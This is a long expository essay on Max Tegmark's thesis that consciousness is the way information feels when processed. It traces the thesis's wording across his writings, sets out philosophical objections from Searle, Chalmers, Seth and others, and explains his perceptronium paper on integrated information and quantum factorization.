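# Max Tegmark's claim that consciousness is the way information feels when processed

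## Where the sentence comes from and what it says

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist and cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He is also president and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI and other powerful technologies. General readers know him best for his books *Our Mathematical Universe* (2014) and *Life 3.0* (2017).

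Tegmark has held in print since at least 2005 that consciousness is the way information feels when being processed. In later versions he adds "in certain complex ways". Roughly, he means that the taste of coffee or the sting of a burn is what some physical activity is like for the system in which it happens. This activity doesn't require a soul, and it can occur in materials other than brain tissue. If he is right, a machine could have experiences, and whether a particular machine does would depend on how it processes information.

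### The wording from 2005 to 2017

The earliest work Tegmark cites for the idea is *On Math, Matter and Mind* (Hut, Alford and Tegmark, 2005), a debate among three physicists. They argued over a triangular diagram by Roger Penrose, in which arrows show matter arising from mathematics, mind from matter, and mathematics from mind. Tegmark took the side they labeled "fundamentalist", which included defending the arrow from matter to mind. His defense opens: "I believe that consciousness is the way information feels when being processed." He put no condition on the processing. Since matter can process information in many ways, from simple to very complex, he inferred "a rich variety of levels and types of consciousness". He added that the human type arises in certain highly complex systems that take in, process, store and output information.

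Tegmark (2007) reused the passage almost word for word in *We're Not Insignificant After All*, a short essay on humanity's place in the cosmos. He wrote it for Edge, a website that asks scientists and writers one question a year, and that year's question was what they were optimistic about. Halfway through, he supports his guess that consciousness can exist well beyond the carbon-based examples we know by describing it, here, as "essentially, the way information feels when being processed". He again sets no limit on what kind of processing counts. He then says that if atoms can make up a human, the laws of physics must also allow far more advanced sentient beings.

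*The Mathematical Universe* (2007), a much longer work from the same year, argues that the physical world is a mathematical structure. In it, Tegmark describes an observer as a cluster of particles that store and process information, and he writes that these processes give rise to "the familiar sensation of self-awareness". So a physical thing has the experience and information is what it processes, although the line, read literally, makes information the thing that feels.

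The restriction appears in *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (Tegmark 2014), a technical paper dated 8 January 2014. There Tegmark limits the claim to information processed "in certain complex ways". He writes that he has "long contended" this, citing the 2005 debate and *The Mathematical Universe*. The 2005 passage lacks this restriction. It uses complexity to distinguish human consciousness from other types of consciousness, while the 2014 paper uses it to distinguish the conscious from the unconscious. "Long contended" is therefore fair for the general idea but somewhat overstated for the wording.

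From then on, the longer version is the standard one. Tegmark (2014) repeats the line with "certain complex ways" intact in a popular article that New Scientist printed on 12 April 2014 under the same title as the paper, *Consciousness as a State of Matter*. Three years later, Edge asked which scientific concept ought to be more widely known. Tegmark (2017), in *Substrate-Independence*, answered with the idea that some phenomena can occur in many materials because most details of the material make no difference to them. He says there that he has been arguing for the long version of the line "for decades", though the earliest work he cites for it was twelve years old at that point. In the next sentence he shortens the phrase to "certain ways" and concludes that consciousness must be independent of its material. The shortened sentence also appears in *Life 3.0*, in the passage that readers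 have posted to Goodreads' quotation pages.

Both forms circulate today. Tegmark's biography on the IAI website uses the long one as its epigraph. The short one started to spread again on the date of the 2014 paper, when an anonymous member of the forum LessWrong linked to the paper in *[Link] Consciousness as a State of Matter (Max Tegmark)* and summed up its thesis, without the restriction, as consciousness being "what information processing feels like from the inside". The short form is close to what Tegmark wrote in 2005 and 2007, so people who repeat it are not really misquoting him, and a critic who attacks it is attacking something he once asserted.

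### What the extra words change

How much the qualifier "in certain complex ways" matters depends on what counts as processing information, and the physicist's notion is very broad. Information in this sense doesn't need a meaning or a reader. A bit is the amount of information in a single choice between two possibilities. A device that can be in any of eight distinguishable states stores three bits, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and a device with N such states stores log₂ N bits. The states can be anything physical. Tegmark's examples are the positions of certain electrons in a memory chip, which determine whether a capacitor holds a charge, and the positions of certain sodium ions in a brain, which determine whether a neuron is firing. Processing means that a system's later states depend on its earlier states in some suitably complicated way.

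A pocket calculator processes information in complicated ways, and so does a thermostat on a loose reading of "complicated". The short form of the claim implies that both feel something when they operate, perhaps very faintly and in a way no human could imagine. On the long form, only some processing comes with experience, and the thermostat may well feel nothing, as most people suppose.

Tegmark's magazine article also contains a reason to think that the short form, which covers all information processing, is false. The cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, processes a great deal of information. Tegmark reports that extensive research correlating brain measurements with what people say they experience has led the neuroscientist Christof Koch and others to conclude that the cerebellum is not conscious.

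The evidence is less decisive than it looks, because people can only report what reaches the parts of the brain that produce reports. If the cerebellum had some dim experience of its own, inaccessible to speech and memory, the measurements and the reports would be the same. A defender of the short form could argue that it does, but would then have to accept that people have experiences in their own brains that they could never mention. Tegmark instead treats the cerebellum as an unconscious processor and looks for what distinguishes it from the conscious parts of the brain.

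The long form avoids the cerebellum objection, but it is unfinished. Saying that consciousness goes with processing "in certain complex ways" without naming the ways leaves very little to check, because a defender can answer any example of unconscious processing by saying that it wasn't one of those ways. Tegmark is open about the gap. Closer to Truth's *Tegmark's State of Matter* quotes him as saying that there "must be some additional principle about information processing in nature" that separates the conscious kind from the unconscious kind, and that he would love to find it. In his 2017 essay the principles are still unknown, although he points to concrete proposals that neuroscientists were trying to test.

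Tegmark relies most on integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. Tononi and Koch (2015) present IIT as a way to calculate, from the properties of a physical mechanism, whether it is conscious and what it is conscious of. In his 2014 paper, Tegmark tries to express such conditions for consciousness in the language of physics.

### A hypothesis about experience

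Tegmark's line is a claim about consciousness, not a definition of the word, as the order of his 2017 essay shows. He first defines consciousness as "simply 'subjective experience'". A driver, for example, experiences colors, sounds and emotions, while it may or may not feel like anything to be a self-driving car. He then puts forward the line as something he has been arguing for. He defines the word the same way in *Life 3.0*, according to SuperSummary's study guide.

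Tegmark's sentence is a claim about what consciousness is, so unlike a definition, it could be false. "Water is H₂O" is the same kind of claim. People knew which stuff they meant by "water" before anyone had heard of hydrogen, and the chemistry could have turned out otherwise. Similarly, everyone is already acquainted with experience before hearing Tegmark's account of it.

As early as the 2005 debate, Tegmark called the idea a "hypothesis" that "has clearly not been proven". He thought that strictly speaking nobody could ever prove it, because he can't even prove to his colleagues that he is self-aware: "they simply have to take my word for it." He also said he had seen no hard scientific evidence against it, and suspected that many of the objections came from vanity and wishful thinking.

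These remarks are slightly in tension. If nobody can verify from outside whether a system has experiences, it is hard to see what would count as hard evidence against the hypothesis, so the lack of such evidence does less to support it. By January 2014, Tegmark instead hopes to find measurable physical properties that would identify consciousness "from the outside", or at least rule it out. This would require some trust in people's reports about themselves, because there is nothing else to calibrate the measurements against.

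The hypothesis also presupposes physicalism, the view that consciousness involves nothing beyond physical systems and what they do. Dualism is the rival view that conscious beings have some nonphysical element, such as a soul. In the New Scientist article, Tegmark argues against dualism with a thought experiment. He supposes that a technology could track every one of the roughly 10²⁹ quarks and electrons in a human body. If they all obeyed the known laws of physics, the soul would have no effect on them, and so nothing to do with how a person moves. If some disobeyed because a soul was pushing them, the soul would be another thing that exerts forces, and physicists could study the laws it follows.

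The thought experiment works well against the idea of a soul that steers the body. It is much weaker against a dualist who agrees that the particles obey physics exactly but says that experience is a further fact that accompanies them without affecting them, because this dualist can accept the whole thought experiment. So physicalism is better seen as Tegmark's starting point than as something he has established. He more or less presents it that way himself. He starts from "It's all physics", as quoted by Closer to Truth, and so he can't add any "secret sauce" to the brain.

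### Which question the sentence answers

The dualist who accepts the thought experiment is raising what the philosopher David Chalmers called the hard problem, which asks why any physical process should come with experience at all. Chalmers used the phrase in a 1994 talk at a conference in Tucson and, according to Scientific American's *David Chalmers Thinks the Hard Problem Is Really Hard*, was surprised at how widely it spread. He contrasted the hard problem with the "easy" ones, such as how a brain picks out objects or controls behavior. These are easy only by comparison, but a scientist could solve them completely without ever mentioning experience.

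In chapter 8 of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark divides the problem of consciousness more finely, into a pyramid of questions. The easy problems of how brains process information are at the bottom. The next level asks which physical systems are conscious, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the pretty-hard problem. The third asks what determines the quality of an experience, such as why red looks the way it does. At the top is the question of why anything is conscious at all. The higher questions are harder to approach scientifically. According to SuperSummary's account of the figure, the bottom is within reach of science and the top is a question for philosophy.

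Tegmark's sentence mainly addresses the pretty-hard problem. In its short form, it answers that the conscious systems are the ones that process information. In its long form, it says only that the answer lies in how a system processes information, not in what the system is made of, and leaves the details open. It also hints at an explanation of the quality of experience, since if experience is how the processing feels, differences in the processing ought to account for differences in the feel. But it doesn't explain how to work out which pattern of processing feels like red.

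The sentence assumes that some processing feels like something, and doesn't explain why there is any experience at all. Tegmark's presentation can obscure this, because he tends to raise the hard problem just before offering the line. In the New Scientist article, he starts by asking "why you experience anything at all" and credits the question to Chalmers. Once he has set dualism aside, the question becomes "why are some physical entities conscious, while others are not?" This is the pretty-hard problem, which the rest of the article is about.

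Hut, one of Tegmark's coauthors, had raised this point in the 2005 paper where the line appears. He granted that studying the brain will shed a lot of light on how people experience things, but wrote in his reply to Tegmark that the fact *that* they experience anything "may completely fall outside such an explanatory framework".

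## What the claim commits its holder to, and the objections

Anyone who accepts Tegmark's claim takes on three further claims. First, a feeling is a physical process, as experienced by the system in which it happens. Second, that process contains information whether or not anybody interprets it. Third, what the system is made of makes no difference as long as the processing has the right structure. Philosophers and neuroscientists have attacked all three, though mostly in work on David Chalmers, integrated information theory or computational views of the mind in general.

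The philosopher Bernardo Kastrup criticizes Tegmark in *Physics Is Pointing Inexorably to Mind*, published in Scientific American, but his target is the view in *Our Mathematical Universe* that only mathematical structure is real and matter is redundant "baggage". Kastrup objects that information is a measure of the states some independently existing thing could be in, so information with nothing underneath it is like ripples without water. This objection doesn't affect the claim about consciousness if the claim means that a physical system feels something when it processes information. In his 2017 essay, Tegmark says explicitly that even a phenomenon that can occur in many materials needs some material. He also believes in the mathematical universe, and Kastrup's objection does apply to that doctrine.

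### Feeling as a physical process

After arguing against a soul, Tegmark starts from a "hard fact" rather than the hard problem in his 2014 paper: some arrangements, such as a brain, feel conscious, while others, such as a pillow, do not. He then asks which properties of the arrangement make the difference.

Tegmark's "hard fact" move is a sensible way to do research. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) defend nearly the same step at length in *From cacophony to hierarchy*. They separate the hard problem from the "mapping problem" of which kinds of organization go with which experiences, and argue that people can work on the mapping without solving the hard problem. They assume only that there is a lawful, discoverable link between organization and experience. Physicalists accept such a link, but so do panpsychists, who think experience is a basic feature of all matter, and many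 dualists. The move therefore doesn't support Tegmark's physicalism, because a dualist could run the same research program and end up with the same list of conscious systems.

Half of the "hard fact" is also an inference. Readers know from their own case that a brain can come with experience, but they can only infer that a pillow lacks it. Tegmark treats this as an inference a few lines earlier, when he writes that inanimate objects "presumably" have no experience. The inference seems safe enough for pillows, but he hopes the method will help with animals, fetuses, unresponsive patients and AI, where there is no agreed fact to start from.

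Tegmark's sentence goes further than the hard fact, because it is about what consciousness *is*. If we substitute his own definition of consciousness, the sentence becomes roughly "what it feels like is the way information feels when being processed". Feeling appears on both sides, so the sentence can't explain how processing comes to involve feeling. "Water is H₂O" doesn't have this problem, since a chemist can describe H₂O without mentioning water. Tegmark could drop the word "feels" and claim that experience is a certain kind of processing. That would be a proper identity claim, but it still wouldn't explain why this kind of processing should be an experience.

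John Searle, the philosopher best known for arguing that running a program is not enough to have a mind, made a similar objection to integrated information theory. In an exchange of letters with Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi in The New York Review of Books (2013), he asks why, even if they could determine a system's exact integrated information from its brute physics, there should be something it feels like to be a photodiode or a smartphone. He calls this his deepest objection. It applies to Tegmark essentially unchanged, since one can also ask why "processing in certain complex ways" should feel like anything.

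One can also try to imagine the processing without the feeling. In *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, a review of Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind*, Searle (1997) asks readers to imagine that silicon chips replace a brain and reproduce all of its behavior. The resulting machine says "I fell in love with you at first sight" but feels no more than a tape recorder does. Because the story isn't self-contradictory, Searle concludes that consciousness can't just consist in behavior or in functional organization, the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts.

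Chalmers imagines a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person that has no experience, and concludes that consciousness is not physical. Searle thinks this inference is invalid. He argues that if the laws of nature may vary, we can also imagine a world with our microstructure in which pigs fly, yet nobody concludes from this that flying is nonphysical. Chalmers replied on his website that from the position of every particle and all the laws of microphysics, we can derive where the pigs are, but not that anybody is conscious.

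Searle's version threatens Tegmark's claim more directly, because the claim relies entirely on the structure of the processing. But what people can imagine is weak evidence of what is possible. Before modern chemistry, anyone could have imagined water without hydrogen in it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, a critic of computational views, writes in a footnote to *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that it is hard to learn about the actual world by "just imagining" things that its laws probably rule out. So the thought experiments don't refute Tegmark, but they do make it plausible that nobody can deduce feeling from a description of processing. In that case, his sentence asserts the link between them without deriving it.

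Chalmers, in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), accepts that the link has to be added, and proposes that it is a basic law of nature. His proposal is close to Tegmark's. It uses information spaces, which are sets of possible states with their similarities and differences. Matter embodies such a space when differences between its states have effects further along some causal pathway. Chalmers observes that experience has the same structure as some of these spaces. Colors, for example, vary in hue, saturation and intensity, and the visual system analyzes light along three axes. He suggests that information, or at least some of it, has both a physical aspect and an experienced one.

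Chalmers leaves open whether all information has an experienced aspect or only some does, which is also the choice between Tegmark's short and long forms. If all information does, a thermostat might have a maximally simple experience. If only some does, the theory needs a further rule to specify which. Chalmers was also less confident in this double-aspect view than Tegmark is in his claim. In his reply to Searle, he points out that in *The Conscious Mind* he called the view more likely wrong than right. Closer to Truth notes that Chalmers's dualism could be true even if the double-aspect view is false.

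Chalmers and Tegmark could agree about what every actual system experiences, if anything, and still disagree about how experience is linked to processing. Chalmers thinks the link is an extra law, and that a universe with the same physics but without that law would contain no experience. Tegmark thinks there is no extra law because the experience is the processing. No measurement in this universe seems able to settle the disagreement, so Tegmark's physicalism has little in its favor on this point beyond simplicity.

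### Whether the information is really there

Searle's other main objection is that information cannot explain consciousness because information itself depends on consciousness. In a passage quoted in the blog post *consciousness, information theory, and brain bugs* (2013), he contrasts mountains, which exist whatever anyone thinks, with money and marriage, which exist only relative to observers. He puts information in the second group, unless it is the content of someone's conscious thought. A computer's voltages carry information about a bank balance only because conscious people use them that way. Explaining consciousness in terms of information would therefore be circular. Searle aimed this argument at Chalmers in 1997 and at Koch and Tononi in 2013, not at Tegmark.

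Koch and Tononi reply that they use "information" differently, to mean differences that make a difference to the system itself. Searle still objects that the photodiode "by itself knows nothing". Chalmers replies that it is an objective fact whether a system has a given organization and so realizes certain information. Searle also complains that everything would then contain information. Chalmers answers that everything has mass too, yet the notion of mass isn't empty. The sun's gravity is strong because its particular mass is very large, and a theory of consciousness would likewise explain consciousness by the particular information in a system.

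As Searle states it, the objection mostly doesn't apply to Tegmark's claim, because Tegmark's bits don't have to mean anything. Searle seems right about meaning, since nothing in a voltage makes it about a bank balance. But a photodiode is in one state in the light and another in the dark, whether or not anyone knows what it is for.

Tegmark himself raises a harder version of the objection. He counts the position of certain electrons in a memory chip as a bit, but asks "on the basis of what principle?" Engineers decide which range of charge in a memory cell stands for 1 and which for 0, but the same electrons have endless other properties that one could sort into two classes and call a bit. These physical differences are all real, but there are far too many of them, and an interpreter seems to choose which ones count.

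Seth describes an extreme case from the work of the philosopher Derek Shiller. If we can divide a system into parts however we like, a bucket of water might briefly mirror the functional organization of a brain, and Tegmark's claim would then imply that the water briefly has the brain's experiences. Shiller proposes restricting what counts as a part, for instance by requiring that parts play their roles through their own causal powers. Chalmers's requirement that differences have effects along a causal pathway helps in a similar way.

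Engineers can settle such matters by convention, but a convention can't determine whether a patient is in pain. Searle, Koch and Tononi agree that experience doesn't depend on an observer. Tegmark therefore needs a way to identify the relevant bits using physics alone. He accepts this and spends much of his 2014 paper looking for one.

### Independence from the material, "twice over"

The 2017 essay contains Tegmark's argument that the material doesn't matter. Laid out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

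1. Consciousness is the way information feels when a system processes it in certain ways.
2. So only the structure of the processing matters for consciousness, not the structure of the matter that does it.
3. Many kinds of matter can carry out the same processing.
4. So consciousness can arise in many kinds of matter.

Tegmark supports the third step with two analogies. The first is the equation for sound waves, in which only the wave speed, about 300 meters per second, depends on the air. Physicists used this equation long before they established that atoms exist. The second is computation. Alan Turing proved that many kinds of computers are universal, meaning they can all perform the same computations, so a conscious character in a computer game could not tell whether it ran on a desktop or a phone.

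Tegmark uses "twice over" to mean that consciousness is two levels up from matter. Particles of any kind give rise to computation if they move in the right patterns, and computation gives rise to consciousness if it obeys the right principles. He thinks this is why people's minds seem nonphysical to them.

The weak point is the move from the first step to the second. The first step refers to "certain ways" of processing, which could include physical details. Perhaps information feels like something only when living cells process it, or only when it spreads through an electric field. To reach the second step, Tegmark has to assume that the relevant ways are abstract patterns, and that such patterns are enough for experience. His opponents deny this assumption, so the argument can't persuade them.

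Universality guarantees that different machines can compute the same function, that is, produce the same outputs from the same inputs. But they may do so by different steps, as two programs can when they sort the same list of names. Even a machine that imitates another step by step may be physically very different from it. For example, one processor may do in sequence what billions of neurons do at the same time. So Tegmark still needs to show that the machines also share the structure that feels. His example of the game character doesn't show this, because he stipulates that the character is conscious.

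The wave analogy has a different limitation, which is that physicists can tell from the wave equation which details of air they can ignore, but there is no equation for consciousness yet. Seth discusses this in terms of separation of scales, where large-scale behavior doesn't depend on small-scale details. This separation lets engineers build bridges without quantum mechanics. Computer designers build it in so that software behaves the same on any working machine. Nothing required brains to evolve this separation, and Seth argues that in them it may be partial or missing. Researchers have begun to develop measures that could test this.

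### Life or computation

Seth argues more broadly against computational functionalism, the view that computations of some kind are sufficient for consciousness. He doesn't single out Tegmark, but he does complain that "information processing" is unhelpfully vague, since information theory can describe almost anything.

Much of his evidence concerns how hard it is to separate what neurons do from what they are. Nitric oxide carries signals in the brain by diffusing freely through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it in too many places to be feasible. Some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, which ties their signals to their metabolism. Brains may also depend on exact timing, whereas a computation in Turing's sense is a sequence of steps that stays the same however long each step takes.

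Seth himself proposes biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He allows that life need not be carbon-based. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay for Noema magazine, Seth (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation.

The biological details are good evidence that nobody could copy a human brain in silicon without losing something. They are weaker evidence that a brain is conscious because it is alive, since it might need its metabolism only to keep running, as a car needs a fuel pump. Seth says his arguments make computational functionalism less plausible but do not disprove it.

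Chalmers's 1995 paper contains the classic reply to views of this kind. Chalmers imagines a silicon copy of a brain that has exactly the same functional organization but sees blue where the original sees red. The brain could be turned into the copy by replacing a few neurons at a time. Two stages along the way must differ in experience even though less than a tenth of the system has changed between them. If both versions of that part were installed in one head with a switch between them, flipping the switch would change the experience from red to blue and back, but the person could never notice, because the processing would stay the same. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that the same fine-grained organization always brings the same experience.

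Ned Block objects, in Seth's summary, that the argument begs the question, because if material matters, experience would change during the replacement, and people don't always notice changes in their experience. Searle suggests that the person might notice but be unable to say so, as if they had lost control of their body. Chalmers replies that this would require a bizarre and arbitrary law connecting physical states with beliefs. The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao doubt that a chip could do everything a neuron does.

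Chalmers grants that such a copy may be technically impossible. He concludes only that if one existed, it would have the same experiences. This helps Tegmark by supporting the principle that organization matters and material doesn't, but only for a copy that preserves the causal pattern neuron by neuron, not for a computer that merely produces the same outputs.

Jeremy Pober and Eric Schwitzgebel offer a different argument in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*. They think the critics of neuron replacement are right, and that humanlike experience may well need something very like a human brain, but that other kinds of consciousness might not. Their argument has three premises: the universe contains, over its whole history, at least a thousand species with complex goals, communication and cooperation; these species have substantially different chemistries;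 and some of the species with different chemistries are conscious.

The figure of a thousand amounts to one such species per billion galaxies, far below the typical estimate in a survey of scientists that Schwitzgebel and Pober cite. On chemistry, they point out that life's twenty amino acids are one of a vast number of possible selections, and that in sulfuric acid, found in the clouds of Venus, silicon could fill some of the roles that oxygen and nitrogen fill in life on Earth. The third premise rests on a principle they defend in a companion article, *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (2026). The principle is that, just as astronomers assume by default that Earth has no special place in the universe, people should assume by default that humans aren't special in being conscious. If only 2% of sophisticated species were conscious,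 humans would be strikingly lucky to be among them.

The argument relies on estimates, since nobody has detected an alien civilization, but its conclusion seems more likely true than not. It supports Tegmark less than it appears to, because the aliens are alive, so Seth could accept every premise and still hold that only living things are conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about silicon chips. Pober would assume that current chips can't support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think they can, while Schwitzgebel is open to the possibility. They prefer the word "flexibility" to "independence", since complete independence would mean that anything could be conscious, even granite. Tegmark doesn't believe that either, because he requires matter that can form logic gates, neurons or other building blocks for universal computation.

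Chandaria, Seth and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a system can be described, in increasing detail: its behavior, its computations, the causal structure of its physical parts, its workings as an organism, and its interaction with an environment. The "critical level" is the least detailed one that still captures everything that matters for consciousness. In this framework, most of the disagreement among these people is about which level is critical.

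Searle remarked that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet. The simulation reproduces the mathematics of the storm but contains no water. A simulated calculator, however, really does add. Whether a simulated brain would be conscious depends on whether consciousness is more like the hurricane or the calculation, and Searle's use of the hurricane example assumes the former.

Tegmark compares consciousness to both computation and waves, but the two analogies have different implications for simulation. A simulated computation is still a computation, whereas a program that solves the wave equation for sound makes no noise, even though sound can travel through any gas. If consciousness is like a wave in this respect, it could occur in many materials and still be absent from a computer that simulates a brain perfectly.

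The choice of level can outweigh the evidence about a particular system. Chandaria and colleagues calculated illustrative probabilities that current AI language models are conscious. These ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending as much on which level they favored as on how they read the evidence. They present the figures as a test of how much the result depends on assumptions, not as estimates.

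Tegmark's sentence leaves open whether consciousness depends on a system's computations or on its physical structure. "The structure of the information processing" most naturally means the computations, and on that reading running the right program would be enough for consciousness. But integrated information theory, which he relies on to fill in the "certain complex ways", ties consciousness to the causal structure of the physical parts, which can differ between two machines running the same program.

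## The perceptronium paper and its conditions for consciousness

Tegmark's *Consciousness as a State of Matter* tries to define the "certain complex ways" in terms of physics alone, without the observer on whom Searle thinks information depends. Tegmark lists four conditions that he thinks every conscious system must meet, and he calculates a value for one of them. That value is implausibly small for quantum systems, and much of the paper is about how to address this problem.

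### From memory to perceptronium

Ice, water and steam contain the same molecules in different arrangements, and physicists distinguish such states by a few measurable quantities. For example, a substance is a solid if its viscosity is effectively infinite. Tegmark conjectures that consciousness is another state of matter. There would be many types of conscious matter, just as there are many liquids, but they would share some measurable properties.

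Tegmark thinks parts of a person's brain are in the conscious state when the person is awake or dreaming and leave it in deep sleep, although the atoms stay the same. He isn't proposing a new ingredient to explain consciousness.

Tegmark considers two simpler cases before conscious matter. The first is memory, which needs many long-lived states. A name engraved on a gold ring lasts for years, but one traced on a pond disappears within a second. A memory has an energy landscape with many separate valleys, and it stores information by staying in one of them. A good memory is also easy to rewrite, unlike a gold ring.

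The next case is computronium, a term Tegmark takes from Margolus and Toffoli for the most general matter that can compute. It must be less rigid than the ring but more orderly than the pond. Perceptronium is Tegmark's own name for the most general matter that has subjective experience. He proposes that it must meet four conditions, and he gives everyday examples of things that fail them:

- **Information:** it can store a substantial amount of information. A raindrop can't.
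- **Dynamics:** it can process a substantial amount of information. A boulder can't.
- **Independence:** forces inside it, more than forces from outside, determine what it does. A cogwheel can fail this.
- **Integration:** it doesn't consist of nearly independent parts. A pile of sand does.

Tegmark calls the combination of dynamics and independence "autonomy". Clocks and diesel generators have plenty of it, but they store very little information.

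Tegmark considers all four conditions necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, so a system that meets them may still not be conscious. In his New Scientist article, he compares them to low compressibility, a property of all liquids that solids share. The conditions therefore describe perceptronium only partially and don't specify how to make it.

The case for integration comes from Tononi. If two halves of a system barely affected each other, each would be unaware of the other, and they would be two minds if they were minds at all. This is a good reason to think that two people in separate rooms don't form a third mind. There could still be experience in each room, so the condition is about where one conscious system ends and another begins. Tegmark offers less support for dynamics and independence, which he introduces as a conjecture.

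He also proposes a utility principle, that an evolved conscious system records mainly information that is useful to it. This is a possible evolutionary explanation of the four conditions rather than a fifth condition, and it may also explain why people perceive the objects they do. An ice cube holds together across a range of situations, so it is useful to notice it and have a word for it.

### Putting a number on integration

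Tegmark measures integration with a quantity he calls Φ (phi). It starts from entropy, S, which is the uncertainty about a system's state in bits. If one cuts a system into two parts with entropies S₁ and S₂, the information that the parts share is

I = S₁ + S₂ − S,

where S is the entropy of the whole. Φ is the value of I for the cut that makes it smallest, which Tononi calls "the cruelest cut". The smallest value is the relevant one because a single clean break is enough to make a system two things, however tangled each side is.

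If two bits always match and are equally likely to be 00 or 11, each bit alone has 1 bit of entropy. The pair also has 1 bit, because it has only two possible states, so I = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the bits were independent, the pair would have four possible states and 2 bits of entropy, and I would be 0.

A system can store a lot of information without integrating it. Tegmark describes a particle in a landscape like an egg crate with 256 hollows. Its position stores 8 bits, but each bit is independent of the other seven, so Φ = 0, as in typical computer memory.

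He then keeps only 16 of the hollows, chosen by the Hamming (8,4) code, an error-correcting code in which any two of the 16 permitted eight-bit strings differ in at least four places. The particle now stores only 4 bits, but anyone who knows five of the eight digits can work out the other three. In the cruelest equal split, each half has eight possible patterns, or 3 bits of entropy, so Φ = 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 bits. Cutting off a single digit can never break more than 1 bit of shared information, so Tegmark reports Φ separately for each size of cut.

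If such a code uses every possible string, its bits are independent and it integrates no information, while if it uses very few, there is hardly any information to integrate. Tegmark finds that a random selection of strings integrates the most information when about half the capacity carries fresh information and the other half is redundancy. A system of n bits then has roughly n/2 bits of integrated information.

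The same balance appears in a grid of small magnets that tend to align with their neighbors. Φ is 0 when the grid is very hot and the magnets point at random, and 1 bit when it is very cold and they all point the same way. It is much larger near the intermediate temperature where order sets in. Tegmark speculates that the conscious part of the brain sits near a similar transition, and that a seizure is a state with too much order.

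Nobody would call a stored code word conscious, however well integrated it is. Aaronson raised a similar objection to Tononi's version of Φ. The example is consistent with Tegmark's weaker claim that integration is necessary for consciousness.

### The integration paradox

The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. If they used a random code, they could hold about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits of integrated information. But specifying the wiring would take far more bits than there are particles in the universe (about 10⁸⁹). The number of bits would have more than ten billion digits.

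Tegmark therefore turns to a simpler model of memory, the Hopfield network, in which neurons influence one another only in pairs. Given part of a stored pattern, or a slightly wrong version of it, the network settles into the correct, complete pattern. A network of n neurons can store at most about 0.14n patterns, so specifying which one it has settled into takes at most log₂(0.14n) bits, or about 34 bits for 10¹¹ neurons. Tegmark drops the 0.14 and gets 37. Since Φ can't exceed the stored information in a classical system, 37 bits is the ceiling, and conscious experience seems to contain far more.

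The 37 bits measure only which memory is active at the moment. Tegmark estimates that the network's connections could hold far more, a few terabytes.

Tegmark suggests three ways to resolve the paradox. The brain may use a cleverer code, people may be conscious of much less than they think, or his definition of integration may need changing. Taken alone, the classical result doesn't seem very paradoxical. Tegmark cites estimates that people are aware of only 10 to 50 of the roughly ten million bits that reach their brains from the senses each second. The comparison is loose because those estimates are per second and the 37 bits are for a single moment, but 37 falls within the range. It is also unclear whether the conscious brain works like a Hopfield network.

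The quantum result is much worse. Cutting a classical system means sorting its bits into two groups. A quantum system can be described in infinitely many ways, called bases, which are all equally valid in the theory. Tegmark therefore allows a change of basis before the cut.

This destroys the integration of the matching pair. One can record the first bit and whether the second matches it, instead of recording the two bits themselves. The first entry is random and the second is always "yes", so I = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. This particular relabeling would also work with a pair of coins, but quantum mechanics adds a much larger set of relabelings and a reason to think that none is privileged. Even a maximally entangled pair of quantum bits (qubits), which shares 2 bits under the ordinary cut, drops to Φ = 0.

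Some states retain a little integration. The best one Tegmark finds for two qubits has probabilities 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. However these are arranged in a two-by-two table, each qubit has probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, which gives 0.918 bits of entropy. The pair has log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, so Φ = 0.918 + 0.918 − 1.585, or about 0.25 bits. For larger systems split equally, Tegmark's figures fall to 0.171 bits with four qubits and 0.042 with twenty.

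As Tegmark notes, Jevtic, Jennings and Rudolph proved part of this result in *Maximally and minimally correlated states attainable within a closed evolving system* (2011). They showed that the shared information is always smallest in a basis where the state reduces to a list of probabilities, so it is enough to try different orderings of the list instead of searching through infinitely many bases. Their longer companion paper, *Quantum Mutual Information Along Unitary Orbits* (2011), narrowed down the orderings that can give the minimum. Tegmark's claim about which list is best rests on a numerical search and an informal argument, so the quarter-bit ceiling for systems of every size is plausible but unproven.

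If the quarter-bit limit on integrated information is right, the brain can't exceed it by encoding information better, because the limit applies to any quantum state. Human experience can't plausibly amount to a quarter of a bit, so Tegmark concludes that his definition of integration needs at least one more principle.

### Dividing the world into parts

Tegmark's freedom to cut a system in any basis leads to a broader puzzle, which he calls the quantum factorization problem. Quantum mechanics can describe the whole world with a state and a Hamiltonian, which fixes the possible energies and how the state changes. Neither specifies which part of the world is a cup and which is a table. The space of possible states can be factorized, or divided into parts, in countless ways. The problem is to explain why people perceive the division that corresponds to objects in ordinary space.

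One can describe light, for example, as waves that carry information from place to place or as a set of oscillators that never interact. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but people experience the world only as the first describes it.

Tegmark proposes that conscious observers are themselves integrated and fairly independent systems, so the conditions for consciousness might select the right division of the world into parts. He first tries independence alone, splitting the world where the interaction between the parts is weakest and then continuing to split the parts in the same way. This looks promising for a deuterium atom, where the energy binding the electron to the nucleus is about 100,000 times smaller than the energies inside the nucleus. Someone could find the division between electron and nucleus from the Hamiltonian without already knowing about electrons.

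It fails for the world as a whole. Tegmark proves that the interaction is always weakest when one defines the parts using the energy levels of the total system. But the probability of finding an isolated system at each energy level never changes. All change comes from relations between the levels, and here the interaction between the parts destroys those relations, a process physicists call decoherence. Each part settles into a fixed state, and "all change grinds to a halt". Tegmark calls this the Quantum Zeno Paradox. The theorem was still a conjecture in 2014, and he proved it in the version a journal accepted in March 2015. It covers exact systems with finitely many states.

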